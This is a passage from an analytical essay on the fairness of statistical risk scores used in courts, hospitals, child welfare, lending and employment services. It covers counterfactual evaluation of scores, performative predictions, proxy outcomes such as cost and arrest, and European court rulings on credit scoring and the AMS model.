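Suppose a score and a judge both overstate a group's risk by 0.1. If the judge gives the score a weight of 0.3, removing all of the model's error only reduces the error in the judge's final estimate from 0.1 to 0.07. But if a child welfare worker has noticed the tool's bias and compensates by understating the group's risk by 0.1, the two errors cancel out when the weights are equal. Fixing the model then creates an error of −0.05. The scores are better by every measure of model fairness, but the worker's final estimate now understates the danger to children in that group.

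A worker who is used to compensating for a biased score would probably notice eventually that it had been corrected and stop compensating, but nobody knows how long that would take. The score is still worth correcting, since new workers won't know to compensate for it, and others may compensate too much or not at all. But because habits may lag, it is also worth watching what people do after the model changes. An agency can do this even without a fixed threshold, by showing the new score for a random half of its cases and comparing the decisions.

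## Scores learned from the results of earlier decisions

An evaluator checks whether a score is calibrated by comparing it with what later happened to the people scored. By then, somebody has usually made a decision about them. A court finds out whether defendants reoffend on release only if it releases them, and a hospital sees how patients fare mostly after its doctors have treated them. If those decisions differed between groups, the comparison reflects their effects as well as the model's errors. This is a deeper problem for separate evaluation than a changing threshold, because it suggests that nobody can measure a model's fairness without taking decisions into account.

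The idea of true risk has the same difficulty. A patient with pneumonia has one probability of dying if the hospital admits them and another if it sends them home. Let D be 1 if an institution intervenes and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y¹ and Y⁰ be the outcomes a person would have in each case. The recorded outcome is then

Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰

A model trained on Y estimates the risk people face if the institution keeps treating them as it has treated similar people. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, say that such forecasts suit gamblers and insurers. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs separate estimates of Y⁰ and Y¹.

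### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a model gives 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B a score of 0.4. In each group, 40 would reoffend if released, so the scores are right for both groups. Judges release everyone in group A, but in group B they release only the 50 who make the best impression in court. The impression is informative, because 10 of those 50 would reoffend, compared with 30 of the other 50.

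| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Would reoffend if released | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Released | 100 | 50 |
| Reoffend after release | 40 | 10 |
| Reoffending rate in the court's records | 40% | 20% |

An evaluator with the court's records would conclude that the model scores people in group B at twice their actual risk. If the developers then lowered that group's scores to 0.2, a model that had been accurate would understate the group's risk by half.

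Missing outcomes mislead an evaluator when the decisions were based on information that the model doesn't have. If the judges had instead released 50 people from group B at random, about 20 would have reoffended, and the evaluator would have found the right rate of 40%. A bank could avoid this problem by lending to a few applicants at random, whatever their scores, but a court can hardly release defendants that way.

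Lenders face the problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) cites Kallus and Zhou's finding that correcting a model to be fair on such data doesn't make it fair to everyone who applies. Child welfare agencies have a similar gap in their records. Earlier work on Allegheny County's call-screening tool predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home, but the county observes that outcome only for families it investigates.

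### Treatments that work

Outcomes can mislead an evaluator even when none are missing. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each all have a score of 0.5, which is exactly their risk of serious illness without treatment. Treatment lowers the risk to 0.1. The hospital treats 80 patients in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall ill without treatment | 50 | 50 |
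| Treated patients who fall ill | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Untreated patients who fall ill | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Illness rate in the hospital's records | 18% | 42% |

The score now looks much too high for group A and slightly too high for group B. Suppose the developers correct for this by lowering it to 0.18 for group A and 0.42 for group B, and the hospital gives its 100 treatments to the patients with the highest scores. All 100 treatments then go to group B. Group A gets none because earlier treatment had lowered its illness rate, and 50 of its members fall ill instead of 18.

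The same distortion can occur if treatment is equally common in both groups but works better in one. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that offers tutoring to randomly chosen pupils, without knowing that its tutor is effective only with boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail an exam without help will appear to produce more false positives among boys, because some of the boys it flagged had tutoring and passed. Coston and colleagues argue that a pupil who would have failed without the tutor shouldn't count as a false positive.

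### Risk under a stated decision

Their solution is to define every measure by the outcome under one stated decision, usually the decision not to intervene. A score is then calibrated by group if

P(Y⁰ = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r

and the false positive rate is the share of people at or above the threshold among those who would have been fine without help. By these standards, the hospital's original score of 0.5 is right for both groups.

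Nobody observes Y⁰ for a patient who was treated, so the evaluator has to estimate it from similar patients who weren't. This requires three assumptions:

- A decision about one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. Opening an investigation into one family, for example, doesn't change what happens to the family next door.
- The data include everything that influenced both the earlier decisions and the outcome without intervention. Nobody can test this assumption.
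- Every kind of person had some chance of going without the intervention. If doctors always treat patients with a certain symptom, the records contain no similar untreated patients to learn from.

The second assumption fails in the first example, because the judges reacted to an impression that nobody recorded. Comparing released and detained defendants with the same recorded data would still give the wrong answer.

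When the assumptions hold, Coston and colleagues combine two estimates. One is a model of each person's risk without intervention, s₀. The other is a model of the earlier decisions, which gives the probability π that a person with the same data received the intervention. The estimated rate of the outcome without intervention is the average over everybody of

s₀ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − s₀)

The second term is zero for people who received the intervention. For everyone else, it corrects the risk model's error and gives more weight to people who were unlikely to go untreated. The result is right in large samples if either the risk model or the treatment model is right, so statisticians call the method doubly robust. In group A at the hospital, a patient's chance of treatment was 0.8, so each untreated patient has a weight of 5. Suppose the risk model wrongly puts everyone's risk at 0.3. At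 that risk, 6 of the 20 untreated patients would be expected to fall ill, but 10 did. The correction is therefore 5 × 4/100, or 0.2, and adding it to 0.3 gives the correct estimate of 0.5.

Coston and colleagues first tested this on invented data, where they knew each person's outcome with and without treatment. The two groups had the same risks and benefited equally from treatment, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. When they compared scores with recorded outcomes, an ordinary model looked better than one trained to predict Y⁰. When they compared scores with the known values of Y⁰, the model trained to predict Y⁰ looked better. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the true results.

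They then took scores that treated the groups identically with respect to Y⁰ and applied a standard fairness adjustment, which equalized the groups' average scores among people with the same recorded outcome. Before the adjustment, people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment had an average score of 0.50 in both groups. Afterwards, their average was 0.42 in the group that was often treated and 0.36 in the other. The adjustment closed a gap of only 0.02 in the recorded data, but it made the people most in need in the less-treated group look safer than equally needy people in the other group, so they would be less likely to get help.

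Coston and colleagues also prove that equalizing a fairness measure on recorded outcomes equalizes it for Y⁰ only if a balance condition holds. The condition is met if, among other things, people with the same risk were equally likely to receive the intervention whatever their group, and the intervention led to similar outcomes in each group. Otherwise, it is met only if the differences happen to cancel out. This result holds even if the data omit some of what influenced past decisions.

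The real data covered more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, with over 1,000 details about each call. The outcome was whether someone called again about the same child within six months, and Y⁰ was whether that would happen if the county didn't investigate. The model of Y⁰ looked badly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because the county had investigated Black families more often and the investigations had reduced their risk. When judged by doubly robust estimates of Y⁰, the model was well calibrated for Black and white children, while the ordinary model underestimated the risk for both groups.

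This comparison can't settle which model is better, because the doubly robust method uses the same estimates of Y⁰ and would share any error caused by something the call screeners knew but didn't record. Coston and colleagues therefore also looked at children whom social workers later placed outside the home. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, it would catch 73% of these cases using the model of Y⁰, but only a little over half using the ordinary model, about as many as if it picked calls at random. This check assumes, perhaps wrongly, that social workers place the right children, but it doesn't rely on the untestable assumption.

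### Predictions that change their own results

In the examples so far, earlier decisions distorted the data. Using a score can also change the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Researchers call such predictions performative.

Zezulka and Genin discuss a well-known case from Pittsburgh, where a model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma unusually low scores because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Suppose that 5 of every 100 such patients die if the hospital admits them and 20 die if it sends them home. A model trained on the admitted patients gives them a risk of 0.05. If the hospital then admits only patients with a risk above 0.1, it sends these patients home and 20 of every 100 die. A new model trained on that result gives them a risk of 0.2, so the hospital admits them again and 5 of every 100 die. Each model's score matches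 the past data but becomes wrong once the hospital uses it to decide whom to admit.

One response is to look for a score that stays accurate after people have reacted to it. If a score of 0.1 led doctors to admit two thirds of these patients, then of every 100, about 3 of those admitted and 7 of those sent home would die. With 10 deaths in 100, the score would be perfectly calibrated in use, but twice as many patients would die as if the hospital had admitted everyone. Zezulka and Genin reject this approach because it makes the forecast come true in a way that harms patients.

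The opposite case, in which a prediction brings about its own outcome, is harder to notice because the prediction looks successful. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that this can happen in sentencing if a high score makes prison more likely and prison makes people more likely to reoffend. They illustrate this with judges who once wrongly believed that men were more likely to reoffend than women.

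Suppose everyone has a 30% chance of reoffending after probation and a 50% chance after prison. Suppose also that judges have imprisoned 80% of men and 20% of women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend on probation | 30% | 30% |
| Reoffend under the judges' old practice | 46% | 34% |
| Score from a model trained on that practice | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Reoffend if the court imprisons everyone with a score above 0.4 | 50% | 30% |

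The model is calibrated for men and women on the data its developers have. Once the court uses it, the gap grows from 12 percentage points to 20, and a model retrained on the new data would give scores of 0.5 and 0.3. Those scores would also be calibrated for as long as the court kept its threshold. An evaluator who checked calibration by sex would find nothing wrong, although the only difference between the sexes is how judges treated them.

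Khosrowi and van Basshuysen present this as a possibility and don't identify a real case. They cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who didn't, and others that found such effects even from short pretrial detention. It is less certain that scores affect sentences, since there is evidence that judges often override them. But in the example, judges created the pattern before there was any model, so the scores can be misleading even if they have little influence on sentences.

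Existing tools seem poorly equipped to detect the problem. According to Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, the developers of COMPAS drew heavily on an older British scale whose creators acknowledged that it did not account for the sentence's effect. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to give courts a separate prediction for each type of sentence. If a defendant's risk is 0.3 on probation and 0.5 after prison, the judge can see that prison would add to the risk. They don't call for a ban on risk scores in the meantime, because a judge's own guess can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to examine.

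Zezulka and Genin similarly propose that employment services estimate each jobseeker's prospects with and without training. A caseworker who sees only a high risk of long-term unemployment could conclude either that the person needs training or that training would be wasted. With the estimates, the caseworker could see which is right. In earlier work with Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most. Some of their high risk was therefore a result of the service's own choices. The estimates also helped with a policy dispute by showing that giving places to the people at highest risk would narrow the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall.

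### Choosing what to predict

Even a model that gets every probability right can be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. The best-known example is a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients with complex health needs. Those patients could join a programme that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

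Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who received extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

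The model was trained to predict patients' costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its cost predictions were close to calibrated. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that Black patients' recorded costs were about the same as those of healthier white patients. In the hospital's data as a whole, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the researchers' two main explanations as unequal access to care and discrimination, including its effects on the treatment doctors suggest and on patients' trust in doctors. The costs therefore resulted from many earlier decisions about whom to treat.

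Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post reports 84%.

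A defender of separate evaluation could say that the model predicted cost fairly and the hospital was wrong to use it as a measure of need. Beigang would probably say this, since he blames the decision when an employer hires by profitability. But the developers had offered the score as a way to find people with complex health needs, so an evaluator who tested it only on cost would have approved a product that failed at its stated purpose. The defender could instead say that the model predicted need unfairly. That seems closer to the truth, but an evaluator can reach that conclusion only by asking what the programme is for.

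People who hold that only decisions can be unfair can easily explain the harm: sick Black patients missed out on places in the programme. An insurer could have used the same scores to forecast its spending without wronging anyone. The remedy is harder for them to explain, because the manufacturer removed most of the bias by changing what the model predicted, without needing a new threshold or programme. The researchers also needed no threshold to find the fault, since they compared scores with illness in each group.

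The developers mistakenly treated cost as a stand-in for need when they built the model, but nobody could have recognized the mistake without knowing roughly what hospitals would do with the scores. The example therefore counts against judging a model only on the outcome its developers chose, and also against ignoring the model when looking for the source of unfairness.

Need is itself a stand-in for benefit. The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and it assumed that they were the sickest. Zezulka and Genin report Swiss results that fit a similar assumption, but they also cite evidence from randomized trials that the people at highest risk often don't gain the most.

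### Arrests and crimes

Criminal justice scores have a similar problem that is harder to fix. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson explains in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that most of these scores predict arrest, because nobody has a full record of who committed crimes. In 2017, American police made arrests for about 46% of reported violent offences and 18% of reported property offences.

Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit a crime, and police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. A perfectly calibrated score for predicting arrest would average 0.1 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, even though both groups offend at the same rate. Similarly, Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often.

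Mayson warns against assuming that every difference in arrest rates comes from policing. Some types of crime really are more common in some groups, because segregation, poverty and opportunity affect who commits them. If policing has distorted the data, developers should predict something less distorted, such as arrest for a serious crime. If they can't find such an outcome, courts shouldn't use the score. But if the difference in offending is real, changing the model would only hide it, and Mayson would rather respond to risk with less restraint and more support.

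An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from scores, groups and arrests alone. In the example, the arrest score would be just as well calibrated if police caught half the offenders in both groups and the second group committed half as many crimes. The evaluator also has to learn how police behave, which means studying decisions made before any defendant reached the court. The figures in the COMPAS dispute have the same limitation, since they count a new arrest as reoffending.

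### Naming the outcome and the decision

Defenders of separate evaluation can accept all this and reply that the evaluator should first say exactly what a score is meant to estimate. For a court, that might be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime within two years if released without bail. The evaluator can then check whether the score is calibrated for that outcome in each group, and how well it ranks people. Zezulka and Genin hold a similar view. They think that once a model predicts outcomes under each available decision, people should judge it largely on accuracy.

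This keeps a good deal of independence, because the evaluator still doesn't need to know the threshold, the number of places or how bad each kind of mistake would be. Zezulka and Genin also mention that Kim and Perdomo introduced a predictor related to the omnipredictor in 2023. It predicts what would happen to each person under each decision, so users with different goals can each find their best policy. Kim and Perdomo showed how to build one from randomized trial data, where chance determines who gets which treatment, so hidden reasons for treatment can't distort the results.

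But somebody still has to choose which outcome to predict, and the health care example shows how much that choice matters. Somebody also has to choose which decisions to consider. Liu and colleagues explain that American judges can release a defendant unconditionally, release them under supervision, set money bail or detain them, so "risk if released" could mean several things. A score may be accurate for one option but of little help with another. At the school whose tutor could teach only boys, a perfect prediction of who would fail without help passes every test for that outcome. But if the school tutored the pupils with the highest scores, it would still waste places on girls who would fail even with tutoring. An evaluator would notice this only by also asking what would happen with tutoring.

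Without a randomized trial, the evaluator must also know why people received the treatment they did in order to estimate what would have happened under another decision. If judges relied on unrecorded impressions more for one group than for another, the estimates would be wrong by different amounts in each group, and the model could seem unfair when it was fair, or fair when it was unfair. Zezulka and Genin accept that assumptions about how past decisions were made must be defended in each case, and that the method has difficulty with interventions nobody has tried.

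Liu and colleagues would go further and test the full effect of using a model. They contrast an advising programme at Georgia State University, which used student data and raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomized trial, with a Wisconsin dropout warning system that seems to have had little or no effect. An accurate estimate of who will drop out doesn't help a student if the school has nothing useful to offer. That is a good reason to run such trials, though a disappointing result wouldn't show whether the scores or the help had failed.

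The options themselves can also change. Zezulka and Genin assume that giving doctors a prediction affects only which treatment they choose, but doctors who read that a patient will do well in hospital might take less care after admission. Similarly, a county might cut its supervision staff, so that "released under supervision" means only a monthly phone call. If one group had relied on that supervision more than another, its members would reoffend more often than their scores predicted, and a model that had been fair to them would need testing again.

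## Who answers for the score and who for the decision

When a model needs testing again, someone has to test it. A county that cuts its supervision staff knows that supervision has changed, but the company that sold it the risk score may not. Each can assume that checking the scores is the other's job. Although Scantamburlo and colleagues hold that only decisions can be unfair, they give model builders duties of their own.

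### What the modeller and the decision-maker owe each other

Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish two roles. The modeller, who may be a software company or a bank's own data scientists, builds the model. The decision-maker, such as a bank manager or a doctor, uses its predictions. The decision-maker chooses the fairness criterion and how much profit to give up for it, because the modeller usually knows too little about the setting. But the decision-maker needs information from the modeller to put that choice into practice, so Scantamburlo and colleagues work out the minimum information each must give the other.

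| Information | Who supplies it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome to predict | Decision-maker | The model may predict something convenient, such as cost instead of illness |
| The protected groups | Decision-maker | The modeller doesn't know which groups to check |
| A model that gives probabilities | Modeller | A yes-or-no label comes with somebody else's threshold |
| The model's performance | Modeller | The decision-maker can't tell whether the model is worth using |
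| A calibration function for each group | Modeller | The same score can mean different risks in different groups |
| The distribution of scores in each group | Modeller | The decision-maker can't work out what a threshold would do to each group |

A bank that earns 10 on a good loan and loses 40 on a bad one needs a probability of repayment above 0.8 to profit from lending. If the modeller supplies only a label, "will repay" for everyone above 0.5, the bank will lend to an applicant with a probability of 0.6 and lose 10 on average.

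Many models produce points instead of probabilities, and a calibration function converts the points into probabilities. Suppose 70% of the applicants with 70 points are men, who repay 75% of the time, and the rest are women, who repay 85% of the time. A single function would convert 70 points into a 0.78 probability of repayment. The bank would refuse all these applicants, including the women, whose repayment rate meets its standard. With a separate function for each sex, it would lend to the women, if the law allowed it to take sex into account.

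The bank needs each group's distribution of repayment probabilities once it has a fairness aim, such as lending to half the men and half the women who apply. Of 200 women, 60 have a probability above 0.8. If another 40 are between 0.7 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 for women lets the bank lend to half of them. If those 40 repay 75% of the time, each extra loan loses 2.5 on average, so the aim costs the bank 100. The bank could not work out the threshold or the cost from the model's overall accuracy alone.

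The bank can also learn from the distributions that it has chosen a bad aim. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite a proof that if a bank requires the same repayment rate among borrowers in every group, its best rule may be to lend to people *below* a threshold. For example, if 90% of a group's applicants would repay and the required rate is 80%, the bank has to turn away the safest ones.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen when users lack reliable performance figures. In 2017 Epic, a large American health technology company, released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study found an AUROC of only 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

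Another of their examples is harder to blame on one side. The PSA, the pretrial risk score from the Wisconsin and Utah trials, was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so courts there that rely on the usual thresholds detain too many people. The developers may not know a court's base rate, and the court may not know that its rate is unusual. The minimum list doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require decision-makers to describe the people they will score. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention the population as a further detail that they omit for simplicity, but in this example it matters as much as anything on the list.

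Naming the protected groups can also be complicated. European data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin or health, with exceptions such as explicit consent. So a bank that asks for calibration by ethnic group may find that the modeller has no data on ethnicity.

### When calculating a score is itself a decision

A credit agency can answer complaints by saying that it only reports probabilities and the bank decides. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), examined this answer in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It added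 that its clients made the decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that a credit scoring case gave the EU Court of Justice its first chance to interpret the article. The court held that calculating a score is such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

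The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores.

Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits credit agencies from this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An authorising law must include safeguards, such as sound statistical methods, measures against discrimination and a right to human intervention. The German court doubted that German law met these conditions, because the statute regulates the use of a probability but not its calculation. German legislators had separated a prediction from what people do with it, much as Scantamburlo and colleagues do.

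OQ didn't have to show that her score was wrong, or that SCHUFA's scores were worse for women. The ruling concerns who must explain and justify a score, not whether fairness requires calibration or equal error rates. But it makes it harder for an agency to treat discrimination as solely its clients' responsibility.

The court ruled on credit scores again in 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes that the court again treated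 the calculation as an automated decision, although one might say the phone company ultimately decided.

One refusal can therefore involve two automated decisions. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian consumer whose online application to an energy supplier was confirmed, then rejected about a minute later because of a score from the agency KSV1870. Austria's data protection authority found that no human had taken part. In September 2025 it prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this consumer for such decisions without consent. It accepted the supplier's automated screening as necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling customers too little about it. This difference follows from the wording of the law, since KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, but it is an odd way to divide the blame, because the company allowed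 to keep its procedure was the one that rejected the consumer.

But not every score counts as a decision. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had upheld an order requiring the credit agency to explain its scoring, because companies could use such scores to refuse payment by instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had relied on this possibility without establishing that anyone had made a particular decision about the man.

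So the same calculation can be a decision about one person and only information about another, depending on what a client did with it. This fits the view that a score matters only through its use. It also means an agency can't tell from its own model what it owes the people it scores. It has to ask its clients how they use the scores, which is also missing from the minimum list. The score and the decision may not be fully separate to begin with, because credit agencies might build banks' preferences into their models, as Scantamburlo and colleagues note in a shorter version of their paper.

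### The EU AI Act and an American sentence

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between the provider of a system and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many systems used in hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates things like their reliability, health or economic situation. Most of the risk scores in this debate profile people this way, so their providers can't avoid the Act's duties by pointing out that a human makes the decision.

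Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for possible biases and tell deployers how accurate the system is, both overall and, where appropriate, for particular groups. The provider may process data on ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor how it works. This is close to the division that Scantamburlo and colleagues propose, though the Act doesn't specifically require calibration by group. The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

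In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court placed responsibility mainly on the judge. The trial judge had referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a method its developer kept secret. The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports that contain the scores to carry written warnings, including one that studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.

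A judge who is warned that the scores might be too high for some defendants, but not told by how much, can't correct for the error. A table of reoffending rates by score and group would be more useful than the warning, and the company could publish one without revealing its formula.

### The defence that a human makes the final decision

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) describes how Austria's public employment service, the AMS, defended its AMAS model by saying that its advisers had the final say. AMAS estimates the probability that a jobseeker will work a certain number of days within a certain period. It uses details such as age group, sex, education, health problems and care responsibilities, then sorts people into high, medium or low prospects. It leaves out motivation, debts, addiction and housing. The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from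 January 2021. They were to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and reach their own conclusion.

In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS as of January unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority accepted that the advisers formally made the decisions. But this was set out only in internal guidelines, and the authority thought that advisers with less time for each appointment might routinely adopt the computer's result.

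A federal court overturned the ban that December. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement, and it pointed to the guidelines, instructions and training that told advisers to think for themselves. The court considered it a separate question whether advisers would simply copy the result, and said it didn't have to answer it.

This was the weak part of the ruling, because a rulebook can't show who decides in practice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned the federal court's decision two weeks later. Under the test it adopted, a result like AMAS's is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what happens to the person. The federal court then reconsidered the case. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found no breach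 in September 2025 and confirmed that the advisers kept full authority to decide.

Advisers can have the authority to change the computer's result without using it. If they change it for 3 of every 100 jobseekers, they might have considered all 100 carefully and agreed with 97 results, or they might have looked closely at only three people. The AMS could find out by asking some advisers to record their own judgement before they see the result, then counting how often they change their minds after seeing it. Because the model uses sex, the AMS could also compare the counts for men and women. Studies of other tools have found that people often override scores, so it would be a mistake to assume either explanation.

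Having a human really make the decision doesn't excuse a bad score, because anyone who gives the score any weight takes on part of its error.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a commercial version of this defence in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He says that vendors repeatedly promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print about a human making the final decision. A buyer that cut staff because of the promise may have nobody left to make that decision properly.

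### Studying the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan doubts that assigning duties for the score and the decision solves most of the problems. He argues that if the question "is this algorithm fair?" is about the algorithm's statistical properties, the answer has little to do with what happens to people, and that examining the algorithm can't answer the question if it is about the whole system of decisions. He therefore calls the usual debate a category error. He wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", including the officials who make policy, the staff who apply it and the people they make decisions about.

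He asks what would follow if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit, which many people consider unjust whatever the defendant's race. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various amounts of time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for defendants with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such defendants. If so, making the scores equally good for every group would not address the main problem.

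Narayanan also uses hiring software as an example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict job performance. One product gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the video's background or glasses to the applicant's face. A product that scored applicants at random could pass many bias audits, because its error rates would be about the same for every group at any threshold. Its AUROC would also be 0.5 for every group, so an auditor has to check how well the scores predict job performance as well as whether they predict it equally well for each group.

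Employers mostly use these products for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call centre work. Poorer people therefore bear most of the burden of performing for a computer, and an audit that compares applicants for a single job can't detect this.

Narayanan also gives a reason to doubt that decision-makers can specify the outcome to predict, the first item on the minimum list. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials learn what they value by comparing particular policies and choosing between them, rather than agreeing on their values first and then choosing a policy to serve them. A hospital might be unable to say how much it values equal treatment against lives saved, but able to choose between two lists of patients. The modeller would then have to show the hospital what different models would do, and the hospital and the modeller would settle the aim together. Otherwise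 engineers may end up choosing whatever aim is easiest to model, although nobody gave them the authority to choose it.

Looking at the whole institution also makes it easier to notice alternatives to a better score. In the clinic with 400 places for 2,000 patients, ranking by score reached 360 people who would have become ill, while a lottery with equal chances reached 200. To reach 360, a lottery would need 720 places, which is 320 more. If the model costs more than those extra places, the clinic would do better to buy the places instead. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending on wider access does more good than spending on prediction.

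### Good predictions and poor decisions

Wang and colleagues, including Narayanan, make a more specific case against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with especially serious consequences. They argue that there is at least partial evidence against each of the eight on seven counts, including poor accuracy, data from the wrong population and a lack of ways to appeal. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

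Wang and colleagues' first objection is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. They found no policy problem as simple as this. An intervention may not help the people at highest risk, as with the tutor who could teach only boys. A company that hires the applicants with the highest predicted sales may lose business if they are rude to customers. Prediction can also narrow the choices people consider. A court that uses a score to predict missed hearings may concentrate on whom to detain and never look for other ways to get defendants to turn up.

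These are good reasons to demand evidence about decisions before using a score, but they don't show that the evidence will always be unfavorable. In the Colorado child protection trial, workers who saw a risk score seem to have protected children better, even though the model hadn't estimated whether an investigation would help. The eight case studies also can't show how common the failures are, because the researchers chose the cases for their importance.

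### Finding the part that failed

Someone who accepts that the whole institution matters still has to work out what to change in it. Kentucky's risk scores for bail helped white defendants more than Black ones, but Narayanan quotes Stevenson's finding that the scores didn't cause this gap. Like Albright, Stevenson found that judges in mostly white counties responded more leniently to the scores, but within the same county Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Narayanan takes this to show how much depends on the people who use a score. But Stevenson could find the cause only by separating the scores from the judges' response to them. If the state had looked only at the overall gap, it might have retrained the model without closing the gap.

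The American health care score that predicted cost had the opposite problem. Asking hospital staff to apply the threshold more carefully would have done little for the sick Black patients it ranked too low. In both cases, people who knew only that the system was unfair could easily have chosen the wrong remedy.

The critics' own methods partly support this reply. Wang and colleagues link each of their seven objections to a particular step in building or using a model. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors accept fairness measures as diagnostics that can warn of discrimination in the wider system, but object to treating them as constraints to satisfy. Petersen and colleagues want a separate check partly because it helps to locate a fault, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the phrase "category error" suggests.

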